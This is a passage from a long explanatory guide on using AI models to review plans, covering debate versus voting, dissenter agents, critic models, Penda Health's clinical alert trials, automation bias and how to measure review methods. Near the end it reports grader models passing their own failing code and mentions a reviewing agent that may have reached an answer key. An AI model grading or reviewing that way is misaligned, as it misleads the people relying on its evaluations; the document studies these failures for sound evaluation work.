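The type of failure is more useful to a reviewer than the exact percentage. No model answered correctly on 21.7% of the questions that required choosing between treatments within one part of a guideline. For questions that required moving the patient to a different part of the guideline, the figure was 77.2%. For example, a breast cancer patient who develops brain metastases may need the section on brain tumours, and a treatment plan can be sensible by the standards of the wrong section. Before comparing several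 models' plans, a reviewer can ask a specialist which guideline or procedure applies.

The best model to pair with the leading one was Minimax M2.7, which came fifth on the guideline questions but answered 57 questions that no other model got right, the most of any model. Some of those correct answers may have been luck. The study doesn't compare nine models with nine runs of one model, so we can't tell how much of the added coverage came from using different models.

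Anyone with some test questions can measure how well two models complement each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the following measure, applied to pairs of answers:

shared-error rate = (pairs where both are wrong with the same answer) ÷ (pairs where at least one is wrong)

Suppose that, in 100 pairs of answers, one model is wrong 20 times and the other 25 times. Both are wrong in 15 pairs, and in 12 of those they give the same answer. At least one model is wrong in 30 pairs, so they give the same wrong answer in 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, of the pairs that contain an error. Comparing answers can reveal an error only when the answers differ, so it would miss the errors in those 12 pairs.

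### Discussion or more independent answers?

In a debate, several copies of a model (or several different models) answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Debates often beat a single answer, but they also use far more computation. If K agents answer in T rounds and read the others' previous answers each time, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)s

separate answers, where s is the share of a normal answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and s at one half, that comes to 20 answers. A fair test therefore has to give the single model more attempts.

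*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) applied this standard to nine earlier studies. The studies had also tested repeated sampling in 123 of the comparisons where a panel beat a single answer, and it did at least as well as the panel in 53 of them. One study covered 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five independent answers 74.7%. The five votes were the debaters' first answers, so the discussion lowered accuracy by about three points.

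In theory, discussion should add little when every agent has read the same request and nothing else, because no message can contain evidence that the others lacked. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that a perfect reader of the request would gain nothing from the transcript. Real models aren't perfect readers, so a message can make one notice something it overlooked. But a message can also lead a model to abandon a right answer, so each round of a debate has the same break-even point as a self-review, c / (c + h).

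Giving the agents different evidence removes the theoretical obstacle, but they still have to pass on the right facts and combine them correctly. When an experiment in *PACE* split the evidence between agents, their debate scored below random guessing on four-option questions.

Other recent experiments mostly agree. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that debates among small models improved on a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three question sets. Debate had no advantage over a vote of nine independent answers, and it scored 2.3 points lower than the vote on one of the sets. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models mostly did at least as well when they revised their answers in isolation as when they debated copies of themselves. In the worst case, a Ministral model scored 24.7% on hard arithmetic with a single answer, 48.3% after revising in isolation and 20.7% after debating.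 The debate also used more than twice as many tokens as revising in isolation.

Some results favour discussion. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that, with comparable computation, the best debate scored 1.3 points higher than the best vote, and a mixture in which models build on each other's answers scored 2.7 points higher. The mixture used five different models and the vote only one, so variety may explain some of the difference. *RedDebate* (2025) found that debate made answers safer than self-critique did for the same amount of output, but self-critique is a weaker baseline than a set of independent answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate slightly beats voting on average, with many wins and losses on individual questions cancelling out.

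If the models do discuss their answers, using a mix of different models seems to help. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. Most of the benefit came from the first exchange of answers, so a long discussion is probably not worthwhile.

These experiments used questions with short answers, and voting doesn't work on ten-page plans. For free text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a panel with one extra call that reads all the independent answers. A reviewer who follows the procedure above already does something similar to that extra call, so a panel is worth adding only if it finds faults that the reviewer's comparison missed.

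### Panels with an assigned dissenter

Panels of AI models often agree without meaningful discussion, critique or checking, which Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) call silent agreement. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, they studied two earlier systems in which models play teams of doctors, and found silent agreement in between 61% and 89% of cases on difficult medical questions.

Silent agreement was common, but it did not clearly cause the errors. One system agreed silently on 64% of its exam questions and on 62% of those it got wrong, so the silent cases were no more likely to be wrong than the others. In the other three comparisons, silent agreement was two to seven percentage points more common among the errors than overall. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant link between silent agreement and errors, but it is weak.

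Their remedy is the Catfish Agent, a panel member whose job is to disagree. (It is named after a story in which a catfish is put in a tank of sardines to keep them lively.) A moderator first judges how hard the case is. In an easy case, the agent only checks the moderator's reasoning. In a harder one, it joins a panel of specialists, points out missed diagnoses and challenges weak arguments. In the hardest cases, it moves between several teams and chooses its own area of expertise. It asks gentle questions when the evidence is thin and challenges the others directly when everyone has agreed quickly. The discussion can end once two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement.

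Averaged over nine sets of medical questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 28.0% alone, while the Catfish panel built on it scored about 45%. But the panel used many more calls to the model, and the questions were ones models usually get wrong. On one set with three possible answers, for example, GPT-4o scored 9%, far below random guessing.

By the break-even rule, such a test favours any method that makes a model change its answers, because few of its original answers were right. A dissenter that raises accuracy on these questions could still lower it on ordinary ones.

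The same problem affects an earlier experiment with GPT-4. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations Using Large Language Models*, Ke and colleagues (2024) simulated clinical teams that included a devil's advocate. They used 16 published cases that doctors had misdiagnosed because of bias. After discussion, the best team had the right diagnosis among its top two in 76% of attempts. But none of the 80 initial diagnoses was right, so the experiment could not measure how often discussion replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

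In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's diagnostic panel a more demanding task. One model played five doctors, including a "Dr Challenger" who looked for contradictory evidence and proposed tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The panel had to request each finding and each test in 304 difficult cases. With OpenAI's o3, the standard panel mostly saved money. It spent about 70% less on tests than o3 alone, and its accuracy was about 80%, compared with 78.6%. A version set up for maximum accuracy reached 85.5%. These figures are for the whole panel, so they don't show how much the challenger contributed.

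Panels can also make answers worse. One panel did worse than its own base model on MedEinst, whose test cases include a single changed detail that alters the diagnosis. A person who joins the discussion can also steer the panel towards a wrong answer.

### Critics that invent faults

Developers can train a model to find faults instead of telling a general model to disagree. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with CriticGPT. Programmers planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it. Other people then ranked critiques of the code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques that ranked highly. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to paid programmers' comments in 63% of cases.

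The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. This is hard to avoid, because a critic that mentions every suspicion will report more real faults and more false ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones. Newer models still raise false alarms. In the *BioPRM* test of biology protocols, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged half of the sound protocols.

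The opposite error is harder to notice, because a critic that shares the author's mistake will approve it. When Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often stronger when the judge and the model it was judging came from the same company.

A critic is more likely to find such a mistake if it has evidence that the author lacked. In the clinic, staff could give the critic the old system's manual and a few sample records. If the manual lists allergies as a separate file and the plan exports only prescriptions, the critic can point to the missing file, and someone can open the export to check whether it is there.

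## Turning the list of failure modes into a better decision

The clinic that is moving its prescription records now has a list of possible failures from its hazard tables, its comparison of runs and its critic, but it hasn't changed the plan. It could leave the plan mostly as it is, like the game developers who mostly kept their designs after a premortem. It could also make the opposite mistake and rewrite a sound plan to satisfy every objection.

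### Sorting the list

1. Merge duplicates. If one change would fix two items, they belong in one row. "The export leaves out allergies" and "a doctor may prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient" are a cause and its effect.
2. Mark each item as checkable now, checkable later or not checkable. Somebody can settle the first kind before the work starts, for example by opening a file. Only the work itself will settle the second. An item is not checkable if nobody can describe an observation that would count for or against it.
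3. Do the quick checks, then decide by severity and reversibility. Severe harm that nobody can undo justifies changing the plan even when it is unlikely, while a minor fault that staff can fix in an afternoon can usually wait. This is cruder than a risk priority number but doesn't involve multiplying ranks.
4. Attach a change, a test or a warning sign to every item that stays. A test needs a date and a result that would stop the work. A warning sign needs a threshold, somebody to watch for it and something for that person to do.
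5. Review the revised draft in a new conversation, because changes bring new faults.

When a failure mode is severe but nobody can check for it, the best response is often a change that limits the damage whatever the cause, such as keeping a backup.

### Eight items and three changes

Suppose the clinic has eight items left after merging. The results of the checks are invented.

| Failure mode | Checkable? | Harm | Decision |
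|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy warnings stay in the old system | Now: the export file contains none | Severe, permanent | Change: export allergies too, and have a pharmacist compare full records before the switch-off |
| The old system can't come back quickly | Now: the supplier says it takes three days | Severe | Change: leave it running for a month |
| Friday night's prescriptions are missing | Now: the out-of-hours doctor confirms using the old system all weekend | Severe for a few patients | Change: move the export to Sunday at 6 p.m. |
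| Micrograms become milligrams | Now: convert some sample records | Severe, permanent | Test on Wednesday: one wrong dose stops the move |
| Long instructions lose their endings | Now: use the same sample | Severe, permanent | Test: include the 20 longest instructions |
| Patients' chosen pharmacies disappear | Later | Minor, fixable | Warning sign: if ten are blank by 10 a.m. on Monday, the receptionist calls the supplier |
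| The new system slows down when everyone logs in | Later | Moderate, temporary | Warning sign: if pages take over ten seconds, half the staff log out |
| "Staff may resist the change" | No | Unclear | Drop it unless someone can say who would do what |

A second review finds faults in two of the three changes. Leaving the old system running would create two sets of records, so the clinic makes it read-only from Monday morning. Moving the export to Sunday would cut the time for the conversion and import from 62 hours to 14, so the clinic goes back to exporting on Friday and adds a small second export on Sunday for anything new.

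### AI alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried AI review on real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes as the clinician finishes each part of the record. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

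*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

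OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. The physicians saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

Showing clinicians an alert may do little to change their decisions. Korom and colleagues counted the visits that were "left in red", meaning that the tool's final response still contained a red alert. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see it, so the researchers could compare the two groups. In the month before the main period, both groups left 35 to 40% of visits in red, so showing the alerts had achieved very little.

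Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, had colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been due to chance, and 13% afterwards. Penda made these improvements at about the same time, so the study can't show which of them mattered most.

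During that first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts to give oxygen and recheck the child's breathing. The alerts weren't appearing reliably at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those treated with the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to the quality of their treatment, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

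### Better decisions, similar outcomes

In a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tracked outcomes for 9,691 patients over two weeks in 2025. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics reversed the result, to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

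Experts who read the notes judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often when the clinician had the tool. However, antibiotic use for fever and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly improve.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's choice about following the advice was unjustified. They may have been too harsh, since a clinician in the room may know things the record doesn't show, such as which drugs are in stock. But if the experts were even roughly right, clinicians failed to act fully on many good alerts. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to act on alerts.

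An average over thousands of ordinary illnesses can also hide a rare, large benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect in an infant. She says she would have sent the child home on any other day.

### When the AI is wrong

Penda's clinicians would probably have done better to follow more of the alerts, but following advice is dangerous when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

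Training people to question AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the mix of correct and flawed advice was worse than no advice.

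Physicians sometimes reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish physicians talked to simulated patients, with or without the AI's suggestions on the screen. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the physicians' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, and 38.8% matched it if they couldn't, presumably because the same symptoms misled both the physicians and the AI.

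The remaining 17 points could be due to deference or chance. Overall, the tool raised the share of consultations with the right diagnosis among the physician's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

Asking the AI to explain itself isn't a reliable safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The clinic would learn more by opening the export file than by reading a persuasive description of its contents.

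### Should the person answer first?

People might resist wrong advice better if they committed to their own answer before seeing the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American doctors and six written cases. One group read the analysis from a customised GPT-4 system before answering. The other answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them.

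The doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, which wasn't significantly different from 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the most practical part of the task, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

This is limited evidence against answering first, because the order also changed what the AI could contribute. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first and in 3% when the AI did. Many doctors who asked for a second opinion therefore got their own diagnoses back. The AI also scored about 87% by itself, so relying on it was usually a good strategy. The researchers didn't plant any wrong advice, and answering first should help most when the advice is wrong.

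The obvious improvement is to record the person's judgement but keep it out of the model's input. The trial didn't test this, though it fits the evidence on removing guesses from requests. Recording the judgement also shows what the review changed. Everett and colleagues could see that scores on the practical questions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctors consulted the AI. Some of the gains may have come simply from the doctors taking a second look.

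### A wrong remark during the review

A review can also go wrong when a person joins in partway through. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) simulated consultations between copies of GPT-4.1 playing a patient, a doctor and a specialist. The doctor model gave its best diagnosis after every turn, so the researchers could find the turns where its diagnosis changed the most. They then reran the cases and inserted a remark at one of these turns, such as "I think you should consider Endocrinology."

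In one set of 25 cases, the doctor model got 15 right without any remark. A remark naming the wrong area of medicine, made while the model was still questioning the patient, reduced this to 8. A remark naming the right area left it at 15, or raised it to 16 if the remark included reasons. In another comparison, wrong remarks lowered accuracy only from 50% to 48%, while right ones raised it to 56–60%.

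The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. The "human" remarks also came from a scripted model that knew the correct diagnosis, and a real colleague's mistakes might be more or less convincing. Wrong remarks made the doctor model order more tests and disagree with the specialist more often. Correct remarks made it more likely to stop early, which would be a problem if the next remark were wrong.

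In the clinic, the manager might read the item about allergies and reply, "The supplier told us everything transfers." A model could easily accept this and drop the most important item on the list. It is safer to write the supplier's statement beside the item as a claim to check, and to remove items only after a check has ruled them out.

### What a review can cost

In the first study at Penda, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool responded often. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes for both groups. Acting on more alerts probably takes longer, so a review that adds almost no time may not be changing much.

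False alarms can also lead to needless tests and treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease, cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly showed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

None of these trials counted how often a review makes people abandon a good plan. The risk is real, since a premortem lowers confidence and a long list of objections can make any plan look reckless. One precaution is to write down the current decision, and what would reverse it, before anyone reads the list. The clinic's manager might write, "We move this weekend unless a wrong dose gets through the test or we can't get the old records back within a day." Because the supplier says getting the records back would take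 three days, the manager then has to change the plan, but having eight items on the list isn't by itself a reason to cancel it.

### Thresholds and the green tick

Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many unimportant warnings that they start to ignore all of them. Early versions of AI Consult raised red alerts for missing details of a patient's history that Penda's clinicians didn't normally record. In testing, acknowledging one alert could trigger a new review and another alert. Penda fixed the loop, relaxed the threshold for histories and let only red alerts interrupt clinicians. Even then, about 45% of visits with the tool triggered a red alert at first. The share fell to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid the usual mistakes.

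Penda didn't compare thresholds in an experiment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides some randomised evidence for selective warnings. In this trial, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than errors that all the models share.

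Any threshold lets some faults through. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final colour with the physicians' ratings, including visits where the clinician never saw the colour. The table shows the share of visits where the physicians found an error.

| Final colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
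| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment, but not about whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. Even so, more than half of the treatments that received a yellow bell, which the clinician could ignore, contained an error. Penda had added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. A clinician could reasonably take the tick to mean that the treatment was fine, yet physicians found an error in a third of the treatments that received one. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact figure is doubtful, but it is far too high for clinicians to rely on the tick alone.

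A completed review of a plan can give the same false assurance. If the clinic records only "AI review completed", the next reader can't tell whether anyone checked the allergies. An entry such as "The pharmacist compared 50 full records on Sunday and found two missing allergies" shows what the check covered and what still needs fixing before the clinic switches off the old system.

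## Measuring whether a review method works

The pharmacist compared 50 records and found two missing allergies, but that doesn't show how many faults the clinic's review missed. To measure that, someone has to try the review on cases with known faults.

Even a small trial can rule a method out. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) tested whether a model could find errors deliberately added to data that people had copied from documents for a literature review. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 entries moved to the wrong row or column. It also approved three of four random passages, falsely citing a page as the source for two of them. A newer model might do better, but somebody would have to repeat the test to find out.

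### Where the right answers come from

Paired cases are the easiest to interpret. The bias trap rate, for example, comes from pairs of medical cases that differ in one decisive detail. If a review flags the faulty version and passes the sound one, that detail probably made the difference. But the pairs test only details that somebody thought to vary, and they don't show how often such details matter in ordinary work.

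Seeded faults can cover more kinds of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each paper had one clean copy and three copies with up to four errors. The errors covered mathematics, numbers, descriptions of cited work and general inconsistencies, and ranged from a typo to an abstract that claimed 140 dwarf galaxies when the study had 14. Recall is simple to calculate because the planted errors are listed.

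Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Models now write many of the planted faults, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that they may plant the kinds of error that other models notice easily, which would inflate recall. In a manual audit of that benchmark, 82.5% of the sampled errors were valid, so a reviewer could lose marks for missing an invalid one. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, had five experts check the planted errors after a model had filtered them. People planting faults in plans should delete steps as well as alter them. Planning an omission is harder than changing a number, but reviewers overlook omissions most often.

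Running a plan in a simulator, as in the simulated kitchen, can reveal faults that nobody planted, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. But a simulator only covers what its designers included. A simulation of the clinic's new software might show that it cuts off the ends of long instructions, but not that the out-of-hours doctor still uses the old system.

Past incidents provide faults that arose naturally and had real consequences. The tester gives the model the plan as it stood before the incident and checks whether the review identifies what went wrong. The main danger is leakage, where the model has already seen the answer. A current model's training data probably includes accounts of the Browns Ferry fire, so identifying the shared cable route would be little evidence that the model can review a plant design. Changing the names may not prevent the model from recognising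 the case. Unpublished incidents that happened after the model's training cutoff are safer, provided the model can't search for them.

A model's familiarity with a field can affect how many errors it finds, even when the test material has not leaked into its training data. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. With a detailed prompt and no access to the cited papers, three models found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. About a quarter of the difference arose because the machine-learning errors were easier to spot without the source. The rest seems to come from the models knowing machine learning better, so a result from a well-documented field may not carry over to an obscure one.

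The answers can leak during the test too. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), GPT-5.4 reviewed documents through an agent that could read files in its working folder, and there is no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentioned the answer key, but this doesn't prove that it had no access to it.

An incident also reveals only the faults that contributed to it. If a review lists five hazards and only one happens, the other four aren't necessarily false alarms.

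Experts can judge whether those other four are plausible, which an answer key can't do. But experts also miss hazards, as the mechanics did with the pruned fault tree. If their list is the standard, a model loses marks for finding something they overlooked. *TREAT* (2025), which compares models' code reviews with one human review each, describes this problem when the human review is incomplete. It helps to have the experts write their own list first, then judge any findings that aren't on it without knowing their source.

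How closely a method's reviews resemble an expert's is a poor measure of how well it finds faults. One system that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 human reviews of machine-learning papers. It found 1.7% of the planted errors in machine learning and 1.1% in astrophysics. The model is small, so its training may not be the cause of these low rates.

A study can measure recall and precision in different ways. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured an AI tool's precision by having people check 316 mistakes that the tool had reported in 60 published papers. It then measured the tool's recall with 90 errors planted in 15 copies of papers.

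### A trial with 40 plans

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether a structured review, using guide words and a list of commands, works better than simply asking a model to find faults. It takes 40 plans that have worked and plants five faults in each. The results are invented for the example.

| | Plain review | Structured review |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 200 | 110 | 140 |
| Faults missed | 90 | 60 |
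| False alarms per plan | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms in total | 80 | 240 |
| Recall | 55% | 70% |
| Precision | 58% | 37% |

The plain review's precision is 110 ÷ (110 + 80), or 58%. The structured review's is 140 ÷ (140 + 240), or 37%. Neither review is better on both measures, so the choice depends on what the errors cost. Let M be the cost of a missed fault and F the cost of a false alarm:

plain review = 90M + 80F

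structured review = 60M + 240F

The structured review finds 30 more faults and raises 160 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile when M is more than about 5.3 times F. If a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the average missed fault would have to create more than 80 minutes of work. The decision is easy if the extra faults include dose errors, but harder if they are mostly blank pharmacy fields.

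It makes sense to count severe faults separately, because a single recall figure weights them the same as minor ones. In Zubeldia and colleagues' machine-learning papers, nine AI reviewers found an average of 71% of minor general errors such as typos, but only 45% of errors at the next level of severity, which included methods that didn't match the results.

The answer also depends on how many faults real plans contain. Suppose they average one fault instead of five, while each review's recall and number of false alarms per plan stay the same. Precision falls to about 22% for the plain review and 10% for the structured one. The structured review now raises about 27 extra false alarms for each extra fault it finds, so it is justified only if missing a fault is at least as bad as losing nearly seven hours of the pharmacist's time.

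By the same calculation, a method's precision can be much lower where errors are rarer than in its published test. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested ways to find errors in data collected from scientific papers. A model-based check caught 72% of the wrong records and flagged 2.5% of the sound ones. Its precision was 84% on a test set in which 15% of the records were wrong. If only 1% had been wrong, the same rates would have given a precision of less than 25%.

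### Could the difference be luck?

Both reviews should cover the same 40 plans, because some plans are harder to review than others. The results can then be compared plan by plan. Suppose the structured review finds more faults in 22 plans, fewer in 6 and the same number in 12. If the two reviews were equally good, the result on each of the 28 plans where they differed would be like the toss of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would happen about 4 times in 1,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

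This is a sign test, which ignores the size of each difference. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes into account how the differences rank by size. Either test should compare results plan by plan rather than treat the 200 faults as independent, since one bad run can miss all five faults in a plan.

A model's results also vary from run to run. Song's experiment used 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed the whole set three times in fresh sessions and found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. A single run could have given a detection rate as high as 37% or as low as 19%.

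This has already affected a published claim. An earlier paper by Song used only the first run and reported that reviewing in a fresh session was significantly better than reviewing in the conversation that produced the draft. When Song later averaged the available runs, excluding one of uncertain origin, the difference in F1, which combines precision and recall, shrank to 1.5 points and could easily have been due to chance. Only one of nine comparisons with the fresh-session review was still significant, and in that one a second pass in the same conversation did worse.

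In the hospital trial, the researchers could run each review three times on every plan and average the three results before comparing the reviews. That would give 120 runs of each review but still only 40 plans, so counting each run as a separate plan would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The hospital also needs to decide in advance how to handle failed runs, because researchers who see the results first can easily convince themselves that the rule giving the better result is the right one. Fourteen of Song's sessions crashed or produced unreadable output. When these were excluded, GPT-5.4 beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash by a margin that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Counting them as reviews that found nothing raised that figure to about 7%.

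### What to compare it with

A structured review might do better than no review simply because the model read the plan a second time. The trial therefore needs a control in which the model gets a plain instruction to review the plan again. The control review should have the same information and start in the same kind of session as the structured review.

A second control tests whether the details of the method matter. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same models three prompts. The shortest only asked for a referee's report. The middle one also named the four types of error to look for, and the longest added detailed instructions for finding them. These are the results for astrophysics, listed as the share of planted errors found, then the share of reports on clean copies that graders judged clearly false. Claude Code, an agent that could run calculations, used Claude Opus 4.7.

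| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 words | 36.7%, 1.0% false | 60.5%, 8.7% false | 11.9%, 7.0% false | 28.8%, 7.4% false |
| 471 words | 52.5%, 19.3% false | 68.9%, 17.1% false | 20.9%, 27.3% false | 53.1%, 16.7% false |
| 5,946 words | 53.3%, 5.2% false | 61.3%, 3.4% false | 37.3%, 5.6% false | 61.0%, 3.5% false |

For Claude Opus 4.7, naming the types of error produced nearly all the gain in detection, and the other 5,500 words mainly reduced false reports. GPT-5.5 found more errors with the middle prompt than with the long one.

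The choice of control also affects how Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewing system, compares. It found 70.6% of the errors, significantly more than GPT-5.5 with the long prompt but only 1.7 points more than GPT-5.5 with the middle prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Skepthical still had far fewer false reports, at 2.8%.

All these gains may be somewhat larger than a reviewer would get in ordinary use, because the longer prompts named the types of error the researchers had planted. Nobody reviewing a new plan knows in advance which types it contains. The hospital can allow for this by including some faults that fall outside every category in its structured review.

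The reviews should also use equal amounts of computation. If the structured review makes three calls to a model, the plain review should also get three, with the findings merged. Otherwise the hospital may credit the guide words with finding errors that two more plain reviews would have found. Skepthical used more calls than the single models and drew on three companies' models, so we can't tell from its results how much its design contributed.

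Even when two review methods use the same number of calls, a difference in their results can have more than one explanation. In Song's experiment, one review by the model that had written the drafts and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by the original model found 64. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the models were different. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, nearly as many as the 82 found by the mixed pair.

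The trial also needs clean plans, with no planted faults. A review that reports faults in every plan will find many of the planted ones, but it will also raise false alarms on the clean plans. If the review also rewrites plans, the hospital can use the clean plans to measure how often it spoils a sound one, and it needs that rate to apply the break-even rule.

A clean plan can still contain faults that nobody planted. Skepthical made 106 reports on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the graders judged only three of the reports clearly false. Song counted every finding that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, so some of these may have been real faults. The hospital should have somebody check a sample of the structured review's 240 false alarms before concluding that the review's precision is only 37%.

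### Who marks the results?

Someone then has to decide which findings match which planted faults. Song used a program that gave points for matching line numbers and keywords. A finding with the correct line number earned credit even if it described a different problem. The keywords were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some correct findings.

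Using a model as the grader avoids the language problem but can introduce bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. Four models strongly preferred the formatted version, while two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Length had less consistent effects. Three models preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones.

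These were chat answers, but the same preference could easily favor a structured review with 40 headed bullet points. Not every grader has this preference, though, since the scoring system in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) gave no extra credit for meaningless padding.

Models can also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested graders on requirements that a program could verify, such as whether code would pass a test. Most models were more likely to pass failing code if they had written it themselves. The ratio was about 20 to 1 for GPT-5, although it was the most accurate grader of code, so it made few such mistakes overall. On a set of medical conversations, the bias moved some models' scores by up to 10 points.

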